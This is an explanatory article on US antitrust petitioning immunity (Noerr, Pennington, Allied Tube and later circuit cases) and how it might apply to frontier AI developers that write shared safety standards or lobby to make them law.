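# Antitrust immunity for AI companies that lobby to turn their own safety standards into law

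## Why does antitrust law leave lobbying alone?

Petitioning immunity is the rule that genuine efforts to obtain government action do not violate US antitrust law, whatever their motive. Lawyers usually call it Noerr-Pennington immunity, after the two Supreme Court cases that created it. Petitioning means asking any branch of government to act, through lobbying, testimony, publicity, agency comments or lawsuits. The immunity matters most when companies ask for a rule that will hurt a competitor.

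Suppose three large developers of artificial intelligence (AI) agree that nobody should release a highly capable model without first running certain expensive tests. They write the tests down, start following them, and persuade a state legislature to make them compulsory. A smaller developer, whose models may be no more dangerous than anyone else's, cannot afford the tests and leaves the market. It then sues the three for conspiring to shut it out. Its chances depend in large part on whether it challenges their request to the legislature, the resulting law, or the agreement they were following before the law existed.

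Such a dispute is likely to involve a safety framework, a developer's published account of how it tests its most capable AI models for severe risks and what it does about them. In a framework, a developer might identify a worrying ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, describe its tests for that ability, and commit to extra safeguards if a model shows it. The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, though each statute sets its own thresholds for which companies it covers. A framework begins as one company's statement about its own conduct, but antitrust questions arise once rivals agree on its contents or ask government to impose them on everybody.

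### What the Sherman Act forbids

The main US antitrust statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", where a restraint is the limit on competition that a plaintiff complains of. Read literally, this would cover much ordinary business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) points out in its guide to the antitrust laws that two people who form a partnership restrain trade in some sense. The Supreme Court long ago limited the ban to unreasonable restraints.

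Courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways. Plain deals among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids are per se illegal, which means that a court condemns them without hearing any justification. Most other agreements come under the rule of reason, which weighs a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The rule of reason calls for a close look at the facts, including the defendant's market power and the agreement's effects, according to the Congressional Research Service's introduction to the subject, *Antitrust Law* (2025). A shared safety test is not on its face a deal about prices, territories or bids, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason to it, but much would depend on what else the companies had promised each other.

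Section 2 covers monopoly and, unlike section 1, applies to a company acting alone. Being a monopolist is lawful. According to the Congressional Research Service, the offence requires both monopoly power and conduct that excludes rivals by some means other than a better product or business skill. Courts typically infer monopoly power from a market share of at least 60% together with substantial barriers to entry.

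An antitrust defendant can face several enforcers. The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act and can prosecute violations as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation (more in some cases) and up to ten years in prison for an individual. In practice it prosecutes only clear and intentional violations, such as price fixing. The FTC can challenge the same conduct under its own statute. State attorneys general and private parties can also sue, under federal law or the antitrust laws that most states have. Section 4 of the Clayton Act of 1914 makes suing attractive to a shut-out rival because it gives a successful private plaintiff three times its damages plus its legal costs. A court can also order the defendant to stop the conduct.

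### The railroads and the truckers

The immunity begins with the Supreme Court's 1961 decision in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (*Noerr*). Trucks had been taking long-distance heavy freight from the railroads since the 1920s, and after the Second World War the railroads believed their survival was at stake. They hired a public relations firm, Carl Byoir & Associates, to campaign for state laws on truck weights and taxes and for stricter enforcement against overloaded trucks. Byoir used what the trade called the third-party technique, writing material that the railroads paid for but that appeared to be the spontaneous opinions of independent citizens and civic groups. The railroads' successes included persuading the Governor of Pennsylvania to veto the "Fair Truck Bill", which would have let trucks carry heavier loads in the state.

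Forty-one Pennsylvania truck operators and their trade association sued 24 railroads, the railroad presidents' association and Byoir under Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act. The railroads counterclaimed that the truckers had done much the same to them. The counterclaim had some factual basis, since the truckers had also used front groups.

The trial court found for the truckers. It called the railroads' campaign malicious, because its only purpose was to destroy a competitor, and fraudulent, because it deceived officials about who was speaking. The court did not find any particular statement false, but it objected that the railroads would take "a dramatic fragment of truth" and distort it by emphasis and repetition. Even so, it gave the individual truckers only nominal damages for the business they lost through the veto, reasoning that the veto was a valid act of government. The trade association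 got substantial damages and a very broad injunction. The court decided that the truckers' own campaign had been defensive and therefore reasonable.

The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Justice Hugo Black began from the point that the lower courts had already accepted: where a restraint results from valid government action, as opposed to private action, nobody has violated the Sherman Act. Whether to pass a law or enforce it is for the legislature and the executive. (A related but separate rule, state action immunity, protects anticompetitive conduct that a state has clearly authorised and, for private parties, actively supervises.)

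The remaining question was whether asking the government for a law could itself violate antitrust law. Black observed that an agreement to seek a law differs greatly from the agreements section 1 normally condemns, in which the parties give up their own freedom to trade or help each other take away someone else's. He took this difference as a warning against treating the two alike. If the Court did so, government could still restrain trade, but it would lose its means of learning what the people affected by its decisions wanted. The statute would be regulating political activity rather than business, and Black found no sign in its history that Congress had intended that. The Bill of Rights also protects the right to petition, and the Supreme Court would not lightly assume that Congress meant to invade it.

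Black then considered three remaining facts in the truckers' favor. The railroads wanted to destroy the truckers, but he thought this irrelevant because people often seek laws hoping to help themselves and hurt their competitors, and people with money at stake supply much of the information on which governments act. He agreed that the planted opinions fell far short of accepted ethical standards, but the Sherman Act "condemns trade restraints, not political activity". The truckers had also lost goodwill with the public and their own customers, which Black treated as a side effect of a campaign for legislation, even if the railroads had hoped for it.

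Black's handling of the truckers' lost goodwill is the part of his reasoning most open to attack. *Free Markets and Free Speech*, a 2024 law review comment by Patel, collects the arguments of critics who say the record showed a clear purpose to weaken the truckers whether or not any law passed. The trial court had found the same. Black answered that every circular, speech and article in the record dealt in some way with weight limits, taxes, road damage or enforcement, and that there was no finding that the railroads had directly tried to persuade anyone to stop using trucks. AI developers are in the railroads' position if they warn a legislature about an untested model and thereby frighten off some of the model's buyers. *Noerr* gives them much less help if they call those buyers and tell them to cancel. Black also left room for antitrust liability when a campaign is a "mere sham" to cover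 direct interference with a competitor's business, and later courts built the sham exception from that remark.

### The coal companies and the minimum wage

Four years later, in *United Mine Workers of America v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court applied the same rule to officials who set wages and bought coal. The case began when the trustees of the miners' welfare fund sued the owners of Phillips Brothers Coal Company for about $55,000 in unpaid royalties. Phillips responded with an antitrust claim against the union, alleging that the union and the large coal operators had decided to solve overproduction in the industry by getting rid of the small companies.

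Part of the alleged plan was to lobby the federal government. Under the Walsh-Healey Act, the Secretary of Labor could set a minimum wage for employees of companies selling to the government. The union and the large operators together persuaded the Secretary to set one for contractors selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency. This minimum was much higher than those in other industries and made it hard for small companies to compete for the TVA's term contracts. Many of the TVA's spot purchases (one-off purchases outside those contracts) were exempt from the wage order, so the union and the large operators then urged the TVA to make fewer of them.

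The trial judge told the jury that these approaches were lawful unless their purpose was to drive small operators out of business. The jury found against the union and set damages at $90,000, which the law would have tripled. The Supreme Court held that the instruction was wrong. Justice Byron White wrote that *Noerr* protects a joint effort to influence officials "regardless of intent or purpose", even when the lobbying is part of a larger scheme that is itself illegal. Phillips also could not recover damages for harm caused by the wage order, because the order was the act of a public official whom nobody accused of joining the conspiracy.

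This is the plainest statement of the rule that anticompetitive purpose does not matter. The three AI developers could lawfully ask for their bill even if they had written to each other that the best thing about it was its effect on the small rival. But White added in a footnote that a trial judge may admit evidence of lobbying, if it is useful and not unduly prejudicial, to show the purpose and character of other conduct that is open to challenge. A jury might therefore see the developers' letters as evidence of what they intended by some private agreement.

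Justice William Douglas wrote in a concurrence, which Black joined, that "Congress can design an oligopoly for our society, if it chooses," but that business alone cannot.

### Statute or Constitution?

The railroads had also argued that the First Amendment protected their campaign, but in *Noerr* the Court found it unnecessary to decide that question. It based its ruling on an interpretation of the Sherman Act, which it adopted partly to avoid a conflict with the right to petition. Lawyers have disagreed ever since about whether the immunity rests on the Act or the First Amendment. *The basis of the Noerr-Pennington doctrine*, a chapter in a legal handbook, calls the matter unresolved.

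Lower courts have increasingly based the immunity on the Constitution, according to the Free Speech Center. A federal appeals court in Chicago described it in 2007 as "an application of the first amendment's speech and petitioning clauses", in a decision quoted by the article *Noerr-Pennington* (2014). The appeals court for the western states took a middle position in *Mairi Tanedo, et al v. East Baton Rouge Parish School, et al* (2013), treating the immunity as a general rule for interpreting any statute that might touch the right to petition. The law professor Tim Wu rejects both the statutory and the constitutional grounds. He argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Antitrust and Corruption* that Congress did care about political mischief by monopolists and conspirators, that the immunity has grown far beyond what the First Amendment requires, and that the Supreme Court should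 overrule *Noerr*.

For a federal antitrust suit over open and honest lobbying of an American legislature, both foundations lead to the same answer. The choice between them matters elsewhere, starting with state-law claims, which a shut-out developer would probably add to its complaint, perhaps under a state antitrust statute or for wrongful interference with its business. State courts must respect the immunity if it comes from the Constitution, but they can interpret their own law differently if it is only an interpretation of a federal statute. Judge Stephen Williams (1995), in *Andrew Whelan, et al., Appellants, v. Tyler Abell, et al., Appellees*, faced this question in a dispute between the founders of a restaurant company and three investors who had complained about them to Maryland's securities regulator and to a federal court. He noted that the Supreme Court had used *Noerr* and *Pennington*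 only to justify narrow readings of federal law. The Constitution could still limit a state-law claim, but it would do so directly rather than through the antitrust doctrine.

Immunity for petitions to foreign governments is harder to base on the First Amendment, which protects a right to petition "the Government", because that may not include a ministry abroad. The argument that the Sherman Act does not regulate political activity applies to these petitions more easily. A federal appeals court extended the immunity to foreign petitioning in *Coastal States Marketing v. Hunt*, which Wamsley (1983) discusses in the comment *Noerr Petitioning Immunity Extended to Attempts to Influence Foreign Governments*. The federal agencies have avoided choosing between the two rationales. In their 1995 guidelines, quoted in the law firm Labaton's *Recent Cases on Antitrust Implications of Petitioning Foreign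 Governments*, they promised to treat foreign and domestic petitioning the same "[w]hatever the basis" of the immunity.

The Justice Department and the FTC kept to that policy in their 2017 guidelines, which include an example close to the AI case. A mining company campaigns abroad for rules that would outlaw its rival's method of extraction, and files a complaint alleging severe dangers to health and safety. If it succeeds, it will have an effective monopoly on the US market. The agencies would not take action against the company. But their promise covers only their own enforcement decisions, and a rival could still sue.

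The other difference concerns deliberate lies. Black wrote in *Noerr* that deception "can be of no consequence so far as the Sherman Act is concerned", which follows if the Act does not regulate politics. The constitutional right may be narrower. Williams wrote that, however broad it is, it "cannot be stretched to cover petitions based on known falsehoods", and he allowed the restaurant founders' claims to go ahead. An immunity that matched the right to petition would therefore not protect people who knowingly lie. But the lies alleged in Williams's case were told to a regulator and a court, and courts have been more tolerant of what people tell legislators. The issue is still disputed. The American Antitrust Institute (2025), in a brief on litigation over Merck's mumps vaccine, objected that the federal appeals court in Philadelphia was shielding knowing misrepresentations even to adjudicators.

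### Acting alone, asking together, agreeing together

Phillips complained about more than lobbying in *Pennington*, and the rest of the case shows where the immunity ends. White's opinion deals with three kinds of conduct that are easy to confuse.

He wrote that a union acting alone may adopt one wage policy for the whole industry and press every employer to accept it, even if it suspects that some of them cannot survive at that wage. Section 1 requires an agreement, and a union acting alone has made none. A developer that writes its own safety framework, follows it and publicly urges others to do the same is also acting alone, so it needs no immunity under section 1. Section 2 could still apply if the developer had monopoly power, and the immunity would then protect its lobbying.

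The union and the large operators did act by agreement when they went to the Secretary of Labor together, but they had agreed to ask him to act, and the immunity exists to protect such joint requests to government.

Phillips also alleged that the union had privately promised the large operators to impose their wage scale on the smaller companies. The union argued that labour law exempted any agreement about wages. The Supreme Court disagreed, mainly for a reason that had little to do with unions. Before the bargain, the union could decide for each employer whether a uniform wage was worth a strike. The bargain surrendered that freedom to a favoured group of employers, which is the kind of surrender the antitrust laws exist to prevent. It had the same aim as the approach to the Secretary and involved many of the same people, but it did not involve a decision by any public official.

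AI developers who promise one another to hold back any model that fails a shared test likewise limit their own freedom from the day they agree. Petitioning immunity does not cover the promise, but that does not make it illegal. The Court sent *Pennington* back for a new trial, and the developers could still defend their agreement under the rule of reason.

Lobbying government is hardest to tell apart from an agreement among competitors when a private standard-setting body writes technical or safety rules. Competitors often sit on its committees and vote on the text. Buyers, insurers and certifiers may then follow the rule without any law requiring them to, and a legislature may copy it into a statute. The same vote can thus be both an agreement among competitors and the first step in a request to government. In *Allied Tube* (1988), a dispute over a private electrical code, the Supreme Court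 refused to treat such a body as if it were a legislature.

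## What did the Supreme Court decide about privately written codes?

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through the walls and floors of a building. In 1980, when almost all conduit on the US market was steel, Indian Head began to offer conduit made of polyvinyl chloride (PVC), a plastic, which it said was more flexible, cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. But there was a scientific basis for concern that PVC might burn in a high-rise fire and give off toxic fumes. The steel companies therefore had both a safety argument against the new product and a commercial reason to want it gone. A large AI developer could easily be in the same position towards a smaller rival's model.

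### The Code and the people who followed it

Sales of the plastic conduit depended heavily on the National Electrical Code, a book of rules for designing and installing wiring. A private organisation, the National Fire Protection Association, publishes the Code and revises it every three years. At the time, the Association had more than 31,500 members, including manufacturers, insurers, academics, firefighters and representatives of labour and government.

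Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia had adopted the Code word for word, and 19 other states had adopted it with minor changes. According to the transcript of the oral argument, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), Allied's lawyer, Marvin Frankel, added that nearly 500 municipalities had also adopted it, either word for word or with minor changes. A justice asked whether new editions became law automatically. Frankel had not read the statutes, but he said it would be enough if legislators looked at the 700 pages every three years and decided that they could do no better.

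The Code also mattered where no law required anyone to follow it. Private testing laboratories, such as Underwriters Laboratories, normally refused to list an electrical product that did not meet it. Many insurers would not cover a building that departed from it, and many inspectors, contractors and distributors would not use a product that did not meet it. A manufacturer could thus lose sales in a town whose law allowed its product. This is called a marketplace effect because the harm comes from the private standard rather than from a law.

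### 394 votes to 390

Indian Head proposed adding PVC conduit to the 1981 edition. One of the Association's expert panels first rejected the proposal, then approved it, which left the decision to the annual meeting in Boston in May 1980. A simple majority of the members present could accept or reject the proposal, and anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote.

Allied was the country's largest producer of steel conduit. It met with other steel companies and its independent sales agents, and they agreed to keep PVC out of the Code by packing the meeting. They recruited 230 new members to vote no. Allied supplied 155 of them, including employees from two divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a national sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' membership, registration and attendance. In the hall, group leaders using walkie-talkies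 and hand signals told them where to sit and how and when to vote. Few had the technical papers they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

Indian Head appealed to the Association's board, which concluded that the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them. The Association approved PVC conduit for buildings under three storeys in its 1984 Code, and for all buildings in 1987.

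Indian Head sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act in October 1981. Allied conceded that it had conspired with the other steel companies to exclude the plastic conduit and that it stood to gain from doing so. The judge instructed the jury under the rule of reason and put the burden of proof on Indian Head. In answer to specific questions, the jury found that Allied had broken none of the Association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. But the jury also found that Allied had "subverted" the Association's consensus process, that its conduct had harmed competition, and that it could have expressed its opposition in less restrictive ways. The jury put Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million, or $11.4 million once tripled.

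Those damages covered only the marketplace effect of leaving PVC out of the Code, not sales Indian Head lost because a government had adopted the Code as law. Frankel objected that the evidence had never separated the two kinds of loss, and the trial judge had also thought Indian Head's theory was really about legislation. The Supreme Court decided the case as the appeals court had described it, with only the marketplace effect at issue.

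The trial judge set the verdict aside. He ruled that petitioning immunity applied because the Association was "akin to a legislature" and Allied had lobbied it by methods acceptable in politics. The federal appeals court in New York reversed his decision, and the Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court by seven votes to two.

### Why the Association was not a legislature

Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the immunity depends on the "source, context, and nature" of the restraint. If the source is a valid government act, the people who asked for that act have absolute immunity under *Noerr*. If private conduct causes the harm, they are immune only if the harm is "incidental" to a valid effort to influence government, as the truckers' lost goodwill was in *Noerr*. Brennan said that whether an effort is valid depends on its context and nature. People can lose their immunity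 for deception before a court or agency that the Court tolerated in *Noerr* as part of a publicity campaign.

In *Allied Tube* the restraint on trade came from the Association's vote, so Allied first argued that the Association should count as a kind of legislature. Brennan refused to treat it as "quasi-legislative" merely because legislatures routinely adopted its Code. No government had given it official authority, and some of the people who decided what went into the Code had a financial incentive to restrain trade. Courts presume that a government acts in the public interest unless someone shows otherwise, but they may presume that a private party acts mainly for itself.

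Brennan thought this suspicion especially justified in standard setting. When competitors, distributors and buyers agree on a product standard, they implicitly agree not to make, sell or buy products that don't meet it. Antitrust law tolerates such agreements because a good safety standard can also help competition. To achieve that, Brennan wrote, the standard should rest on objective expert judgment, and the association's procedures should prevent bias by members with something to gain.

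### The argument that nearly worked

Allied's other argument was better, and Brennan said it had "some force". Allied argued that most of the damage to competition came from the predictable adoption of the Code by states and cities. These governments lacked the money or expertise to second-guess the Code, so anyone who wanted to influence the law on conduit would sensibly start with the Association. The effect on the market was therefore a by-product of a campaign for legislation.

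Brennan accepted much of this. He agreed that Allied was genuinely trying to influence government, since many governments had adopted the 1981 Code, and that the marketplace effect was "in the main, incidental" to that effort. He also agreed that it did not matter that Allied had approached officials indirectly, because the railroads in *Noerr* had done the same by appealing to the public.

Justice Brennan rejected Allied's claim that genuinely aiming to influence government was enough for immunity. Under that rule, competitors could fix a price and claim immunity because they meant to propose it to a regulator. The effectiveness of Allied's method did not settle the matter either. Bribery may sometimes be the most effective way to influence an official, but the Court had never suggested that it deserved protection. Although Allied's aim was mainly legislative, Brennan still had to consider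 what it had done and where.

The steel companies had acted inside a private process that had long been subject to antitrust law, whether or not a legislature was likely to adopt the result. They had also organised the votes by which the Association made its decision, which went beyond trying to persuade an independent decision-maker. Because the members included makers, distributors and buyers of conduit, the vote was partly an exercise of market power. Brennan concluded that this was "commercial activity with a political impact", whereas *Noerr* had protected political activity with a commercial impact.

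The two phrases would not be enough to decide a hard case, and Brennan admitted in a footnote that this one was "close to the line". The difference between persuading and deciding is more useful to a court. At the argument, Justice Antonin Scalia asked about steel companies that, instead of packing the hall, had taken a three-month course in public speaking and argued eloquently. Indian Head's lawyer, Fredric Yerman, saw no violation in that, or in a joint pamphlet, provided their information was correct. Scalia observed that a person who packed the Iowa caucuses would get credit for clever politics. Yerman answered that *Noerr* exists to protect speech and debate, and that debate is worthless if one side can bring in 220 people who will vote no whatever they hear.

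### What the holding covers

Brennan confined his ruling to cases like the one before him. A company has no petitioning immunity, he wrote, "at least where, as here," it has an economic interest and exercises decision-making authority in writing a product standard for a private association made up of market participants. Even then, it loses immunity only from liability for the effect that the standard has "of its own force in the marketplace".

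The conditions in that formula limit the ruling's reach. It applies only to parties with an economic interest, which excludes an academic or fire chief who votes on conduit but does not sell any. Brennan noted that many associations consist of experts with no stake in suppressing competition. A steel company that argues against PVC but leaves the vote to others has an interest but no decision-making authority. The association must also include market participants, because their agreement on a standard amounts to an agreement not to trade in the excluded product. The ruling covers only marketplace effects, so it gave Indian Head no claim for sales it lost because a state had made the Code law. The words "at least" leave open whether a company might lose immunity in other situations.

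Brennan also wrote that Allied could have joined other opponents of PVC in lobbying state and local governments directly, running publicity campaigns and using other traditional means of political expression, all with "full antitrust immunity". If governments were harder to persuade that way, he thought, it was because they trusted the nonpartisan process that Allied had undermined. Allied was also free to present accurate scientific evidence to a nonpartisan standard-setting body and argue for it vigorously, although Brennan did not expressly promise full immunity for this. But by stacking the body with voters who shared its economic interest, Allied exposed itself to liability for the direct harm.

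If large AI developers vote a safety test into an industry standard before they ask for a law, and customers drop a rival because of it, the developers cannot rely on antitrust immunity merely because they always intended to take the standard to the legislature.

### Justice White's objections

Justice Byron White, who had written the Court's opinion in *Pennington*, dissented, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor. White thought the case for immunity was stronger than in *Noerr*. The railroads had spread publicity in the hope that officials would eventually notice, whereas the Association drafted what was in effect model legislation, which nearly every state adopted. If legislatures held their own hearings and wrote electrical codes from scratch, Allied and its supporters could jointly testify against PVC without antitrust risk, whatever their motives. White saw no reason they should lose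 that protection because the states had left the drafting to a private group.

White also thought the majority's test was unworkable. Brennan repeatedly said that everything depended on "context and nature", and White complained that lower courts would get no intelligible guidance on what this meant.

White worried that the ruling would make people with useful knowledge keep quiet. More than 400 private organisations were writing codes and standards at the time, and any safety standard will shut out some products. If Allied had packed no meeting and had simply convinced the Association, in good faith, that PVC was dangerous, Indian Head would have suffered the same loss and could have brought the same suit, and a jury would have had to decide whether the conduit was safe. An association could escape the ruling by denying a vote to anyone with an economic interest, but legislatures rely on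 these bodies because their members understand the products, and most people with that understanding design, make or sell them. White accepted that abuses happened occasionally, but he thought the sham exception was enough to deal with them.

Brennan replied to White in footnotes. He conceded that the line was hard to draw, but said that White had offered no intelligible way to separate Allied's conduct from price agreements and boycotts that nobody thought immune. The sham exception could not make that separation, because Allied really had wanted government to act. An appeals court in the west had expanded the word "sham" to cover genuine petitioning by improper means. Brennan thought that this turned it into a label for any conduct a court found unworthy of protection, and he noted that the same court had applied the label to the activity White would protect. He also said that White had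 misread the ruling, which did not apply to companies that merely try to persuade others to exclude a product.

This last reply answers only part of White's objection, because it protects a company that argues but does not vote, and members of these associations commonly do both. A steel company that made an honest case against PVC and then cast its one ordinary vote would still be an economically interested party exercising some decision-making authority. Under the holding's wording, it would have no immunity from a suit over the standard's effect in the marketplace and would have to defend its conduct under the antitrust laws themselves.

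### Defending a standard without immunity

Such a company might well win. In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether the vote against PVC violated the Sherman Act. It had agreed to consider that question but then dropped it, which left the jury's verdict standing. Brennan wrote that once immunity was gone, the issue "collapses into the issue of antitrust liability", and he declined to set rules for deciding liability.

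His opinion still gives some idea of what a court would look for. A standard is easier to defend if experts chose it for objective reasons and the association's procedures kept interested members from controlling the outcome. Obeying the association's own rules is not enough, because the rules may contain no such safeguards. One justice tested this at oral argument by asking whether *Noerr* would apply if the Association had a rule giving the steel conduit makers a veto over changes to the Code. Frankel admitted he could not argue that it would.

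The jury believed that Allied's fears about safety were partly genuine but still found that it had restrained trade unreasonably, apparently because of how it had won the vote. Yerman had trouble telling the justices how much organising would be too much. He was inclined to think that Allied could lawfully have telephoned its friends among the existing members and urged them all to attend. He also did not think there would have been a lawsuit if the steel companies had brought ten people instead of their usual five. Chief Justice William Rehnquist asked where the cutoff was, and complained that Yerman's approach would send every such question to a jury. Scalia wanted a rule that would tell participants in advance what could expose them to triple damages.

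The Court never provided that rule. Developers that write a shared safety test can therefore have a good defence and still spend years in court proving it. Immunity would help them much more, because it could end the claim before a court considered whether the test did more good than harm.

### How closely do AI industry bodies match?

The nearest existing counterpart to the Association is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In some respects it fits the *Allied Tube* holding better than the Association did. According to its *Membership* page, a firm that wants to join must prove that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, commit to at least three years of financial support, and have safety reviews that may lead it to delay or suspend a model's deployment. These criteria exclude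 the kinds of insurers, academics and firefighters who diluted the manufacturers' influence in Boston. Every member is a market participant with an economic interest in what the industry treats as safe.

It is harder to tell whether members of the Frontier Model Forum exercise decision-making authority over what it publishes. The Forum's *Our mission* describes an executive director who leads the organisation and an operating board of member representatives who oversee it. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Neither document contains voting rules or identifies who approves a publication. If the board approves each text, its members are in roughly the same position as Allied's voters. If the staff decide after hearing from the companies, a member looks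 more like a manufacturer presenting evidence to an independent panel.

The Forum's publications are less like a product standard. A brief from May 2025, for instance, describes an "emerging industry consensus" on a biosafety threshold, the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. This is guidance on when to examine a model more closely, whereas the Code specified which kinds of conduit builders could use. A rival would also need to show that customers or insurers had rejected its model because of the Forum's guidance.

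The Forum adds that it does not lobby. Its members can still lobby for themselves and give its documents to legislators. But if a rival sued them over how they wrote a document, they would find it harder than Allied did to argue that their conduct was a step towards legislation. Allied could at least point to a Code that 44 states had adopted in some form.

A closer match to the Association may be coming. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, an idea that came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to press reports cited in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*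 (2026). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. It is modeled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but that plan stalled along with a draft executive order, and they now intend to go ahead without it. The new body would then have no more official authority than the Association had.

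Its membership rules are still undecided, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Meta and many open-source developers, which let others download and modify their models, would probably escape the first round of evaluations. They could come under the standards later if their models reached a threshold the authority itself would set. Some people in the industry already fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers will have little part in writing its standards.

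If the three founders voted on those standards, all the conditions about who decides would be met. A required test before release also resembles a product standard much more than the Forum's guidance does. The marketplace effect could follow if insurers or corporate customers began to require a report from a certified auditor, much as distributors required conduit that met the Code. Stan reports that nobody has yet set out the authority's enforcement powers. Those powers matter because, as Brennan noted, joint efforts to enforce a private standard face stricter antitrust scrutiny than mere agreement on one.

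The founders could reduce their exposure by letting only people with no stake in any developer vote. White's objection would then apply, since many of those who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Alternatively, the founders could keep their votes, add safeguards against bias, and rely on a defence under the rule of reason. In either case, a developer that sued over the marketplace effect would have to prove that it lost business because customers, insurers or auditors followed the private standard. That becomes much harder to prove once a state has written the same standard into law.

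## Is the harm caused by the law or by the private standard?

Since *Allied Tube*, courts have divided a plaintiff's losses by whether the government or the private standard caused them. The companies behind a standard are immune for sales that a rival loses because a government adopted it, but they can be liable for sales lost because customers follow the standard on their own. The two kinds of loss are easy to separate when a statute bans a product in one state and customers in another state reject it on their own. They are harder to separate when an official relies on a private code that no legislature has enacted, or when customers avoid a product partly because they expect a regulator to reject it. Most of the law on these harder cases comes from the regional federal appeals courts, called circuits, whose rulings bind only the trial courts in their own regions.

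### Permits that fire chiefs refused

Sessions Tank Liners repaired leaking underground tanks that held hazardous fluids. It cut each tank open, lined it with epoxy and sealed it again. The lining cost about as much as a new tank, but customers avoided a long interruption to business and the expense of digging up the old tank. In most places Sessions needed permits from the local fire chief or fire marshal, and for years it got them without trouble.

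Its competitor Joor Manufacturing, which made new steel tanks, found a way to change that through a private code, the Uniform Fire Code. The Western Fire Chiefs Association, whose voting members were fire chiefs and other public employees, published the code, and many local governments enacted each new edition. In some places that had not enacted it, officials enforced it anyway by refusing permits for anything that did not conform. Manufacturers could not vote on the final text, but they could join the subcommittees that drafted it. Joor's president, Howard Robbins, volunteered for the one on flammable liquids.

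After Sessions's representatives presented to the subcommittee and left, Robbins persuaded its members to require the removal of leaking tanks, which amounted to a ban on lining. He told them that lining was unsafe and would void a tank's certification by Underwriters Laboratories, which could make the Association liable. The trial judge later found that he had knowingly made false statements. Robbins also wrote to fire officials, public bodies and customer groups about the coming change. Fire officials in many places began refusing permits, and Sessions's business declined sharply.

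The trial judge in *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Manufacturing, Inc.* held Joor liable because, in his view, deceiving a subcommittee was not a valid effort to influence government. In 1994 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed him by two votes to one. Judge Canby wrote that the trial judge had overlooked which losses the jury compensated in *Allied Tube*. Indian Head recovered only for losses in places where its plastic conduit was still legal. Sessions had not identified one customer who turned down lining because of the code in a place where officials still allowed lining. All its proven losses came from refused permits, so Joor was immune regardless of what Robbins had said to get the code changed.

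Canby was mainly concerned that, to reach the opposite result, a court would have to work out why each fire chief refused each permit and whether he would have done so without Robbins. The Supreme Court had warned against analyzing official decisions in this way. The trial judge had proposed to give Joor immunity only if the officials' decisions were an "intervening cause" that broke the link between Robbins and the loss. Canby answered persuasively that this test would protect only companies whose lobbying had made no difference, and they would not be liable anyway.

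The ruling protects defendants even where no council has voted for the private code, because an official's refusal to issue a permit is still government action even if the official merely relied on the code. But it left open claims based on marketplace effects. Sessions would have had evidence of such an effect if it had found customers in towns that still issued permits who rejected lining after reading Robbins's letters.

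A plaintiff's case is even weaker when its competitor goes straight to a public agency. Easi-Set held a trademark on the tapered ends of concrete traffic barriers, which form a V where two barriers meet. According to Tricon, a competitor, Easi-Set's employees gave Texas officials design specifications without mentioning the trademark. The Texas Department of Transportation and local governments required the V in a significant percentage of their barriers, and Tricon complained that it had to pay unreasonably high royalties to use the shape. Tricon alleged that the V had no legitimate purpose, but admitted that the shape took less concrete and cost less to make.

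In *Tricon Precast, Ltd. v. Easi Set Indus., Inc.* (2019), a federal judge in the Southern District of Texas dismissed Tricon's antitrust claims and refused to let it amend them. The law firm Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* explains that the judge thought that Easi-Set could reasonably have expected to succeed even if it had disclosed the trademark, and that successful lobbying could not be a sham. No private body had voted on the design, and Tricon's complaint was about what public bodies required for their own roads.

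### How independent must the government's decision be?

A state may copy a private standard without studying it closely, so plaintiffs have argued that the private body makes the real decision and the state merely approves it. The Massachusetts School of Law made this argument against the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation that accredits law schools.

The school opened in 1988, charged $9,000 a year and recruited older, working-class and minority students. In February 1994 the ABA confirmed its refusal to accredit the school. The ABA's accreditation committee had listed 11 failings. Among them, the school had too many students per teacher, relied heavily on part-time staff, and neither used the standard admission test nor showed that its own test worked. The school alleged that a self-interested group of legal educators was using these standards to keep out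 a cheaper competitor. It said its entering classes fell to 40% of their earlier size.

In *Massachusetts School of Law at Andover, Inc. v. American Bar Association* (1997), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the states were responsible for any students the school lost because of bar admission rules, so the ABA owed nothing for them. Every state accepted a degree from an ABA-accredited school as enough legal education for admission to the bar, and most would not let the Massachusetts school's graduates take the bar exam. The school argued that the states had given the ABA "carte-blanche" authority to decide who could take it. The court called this "simply wrong" because every state kept the final decision. Many states accepted other routes, such as an apprenticeship or practice in another state. New Hampshire had waived its rule for the school's graduates in 1995, and Maryland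 had let some of them take the exam individually.

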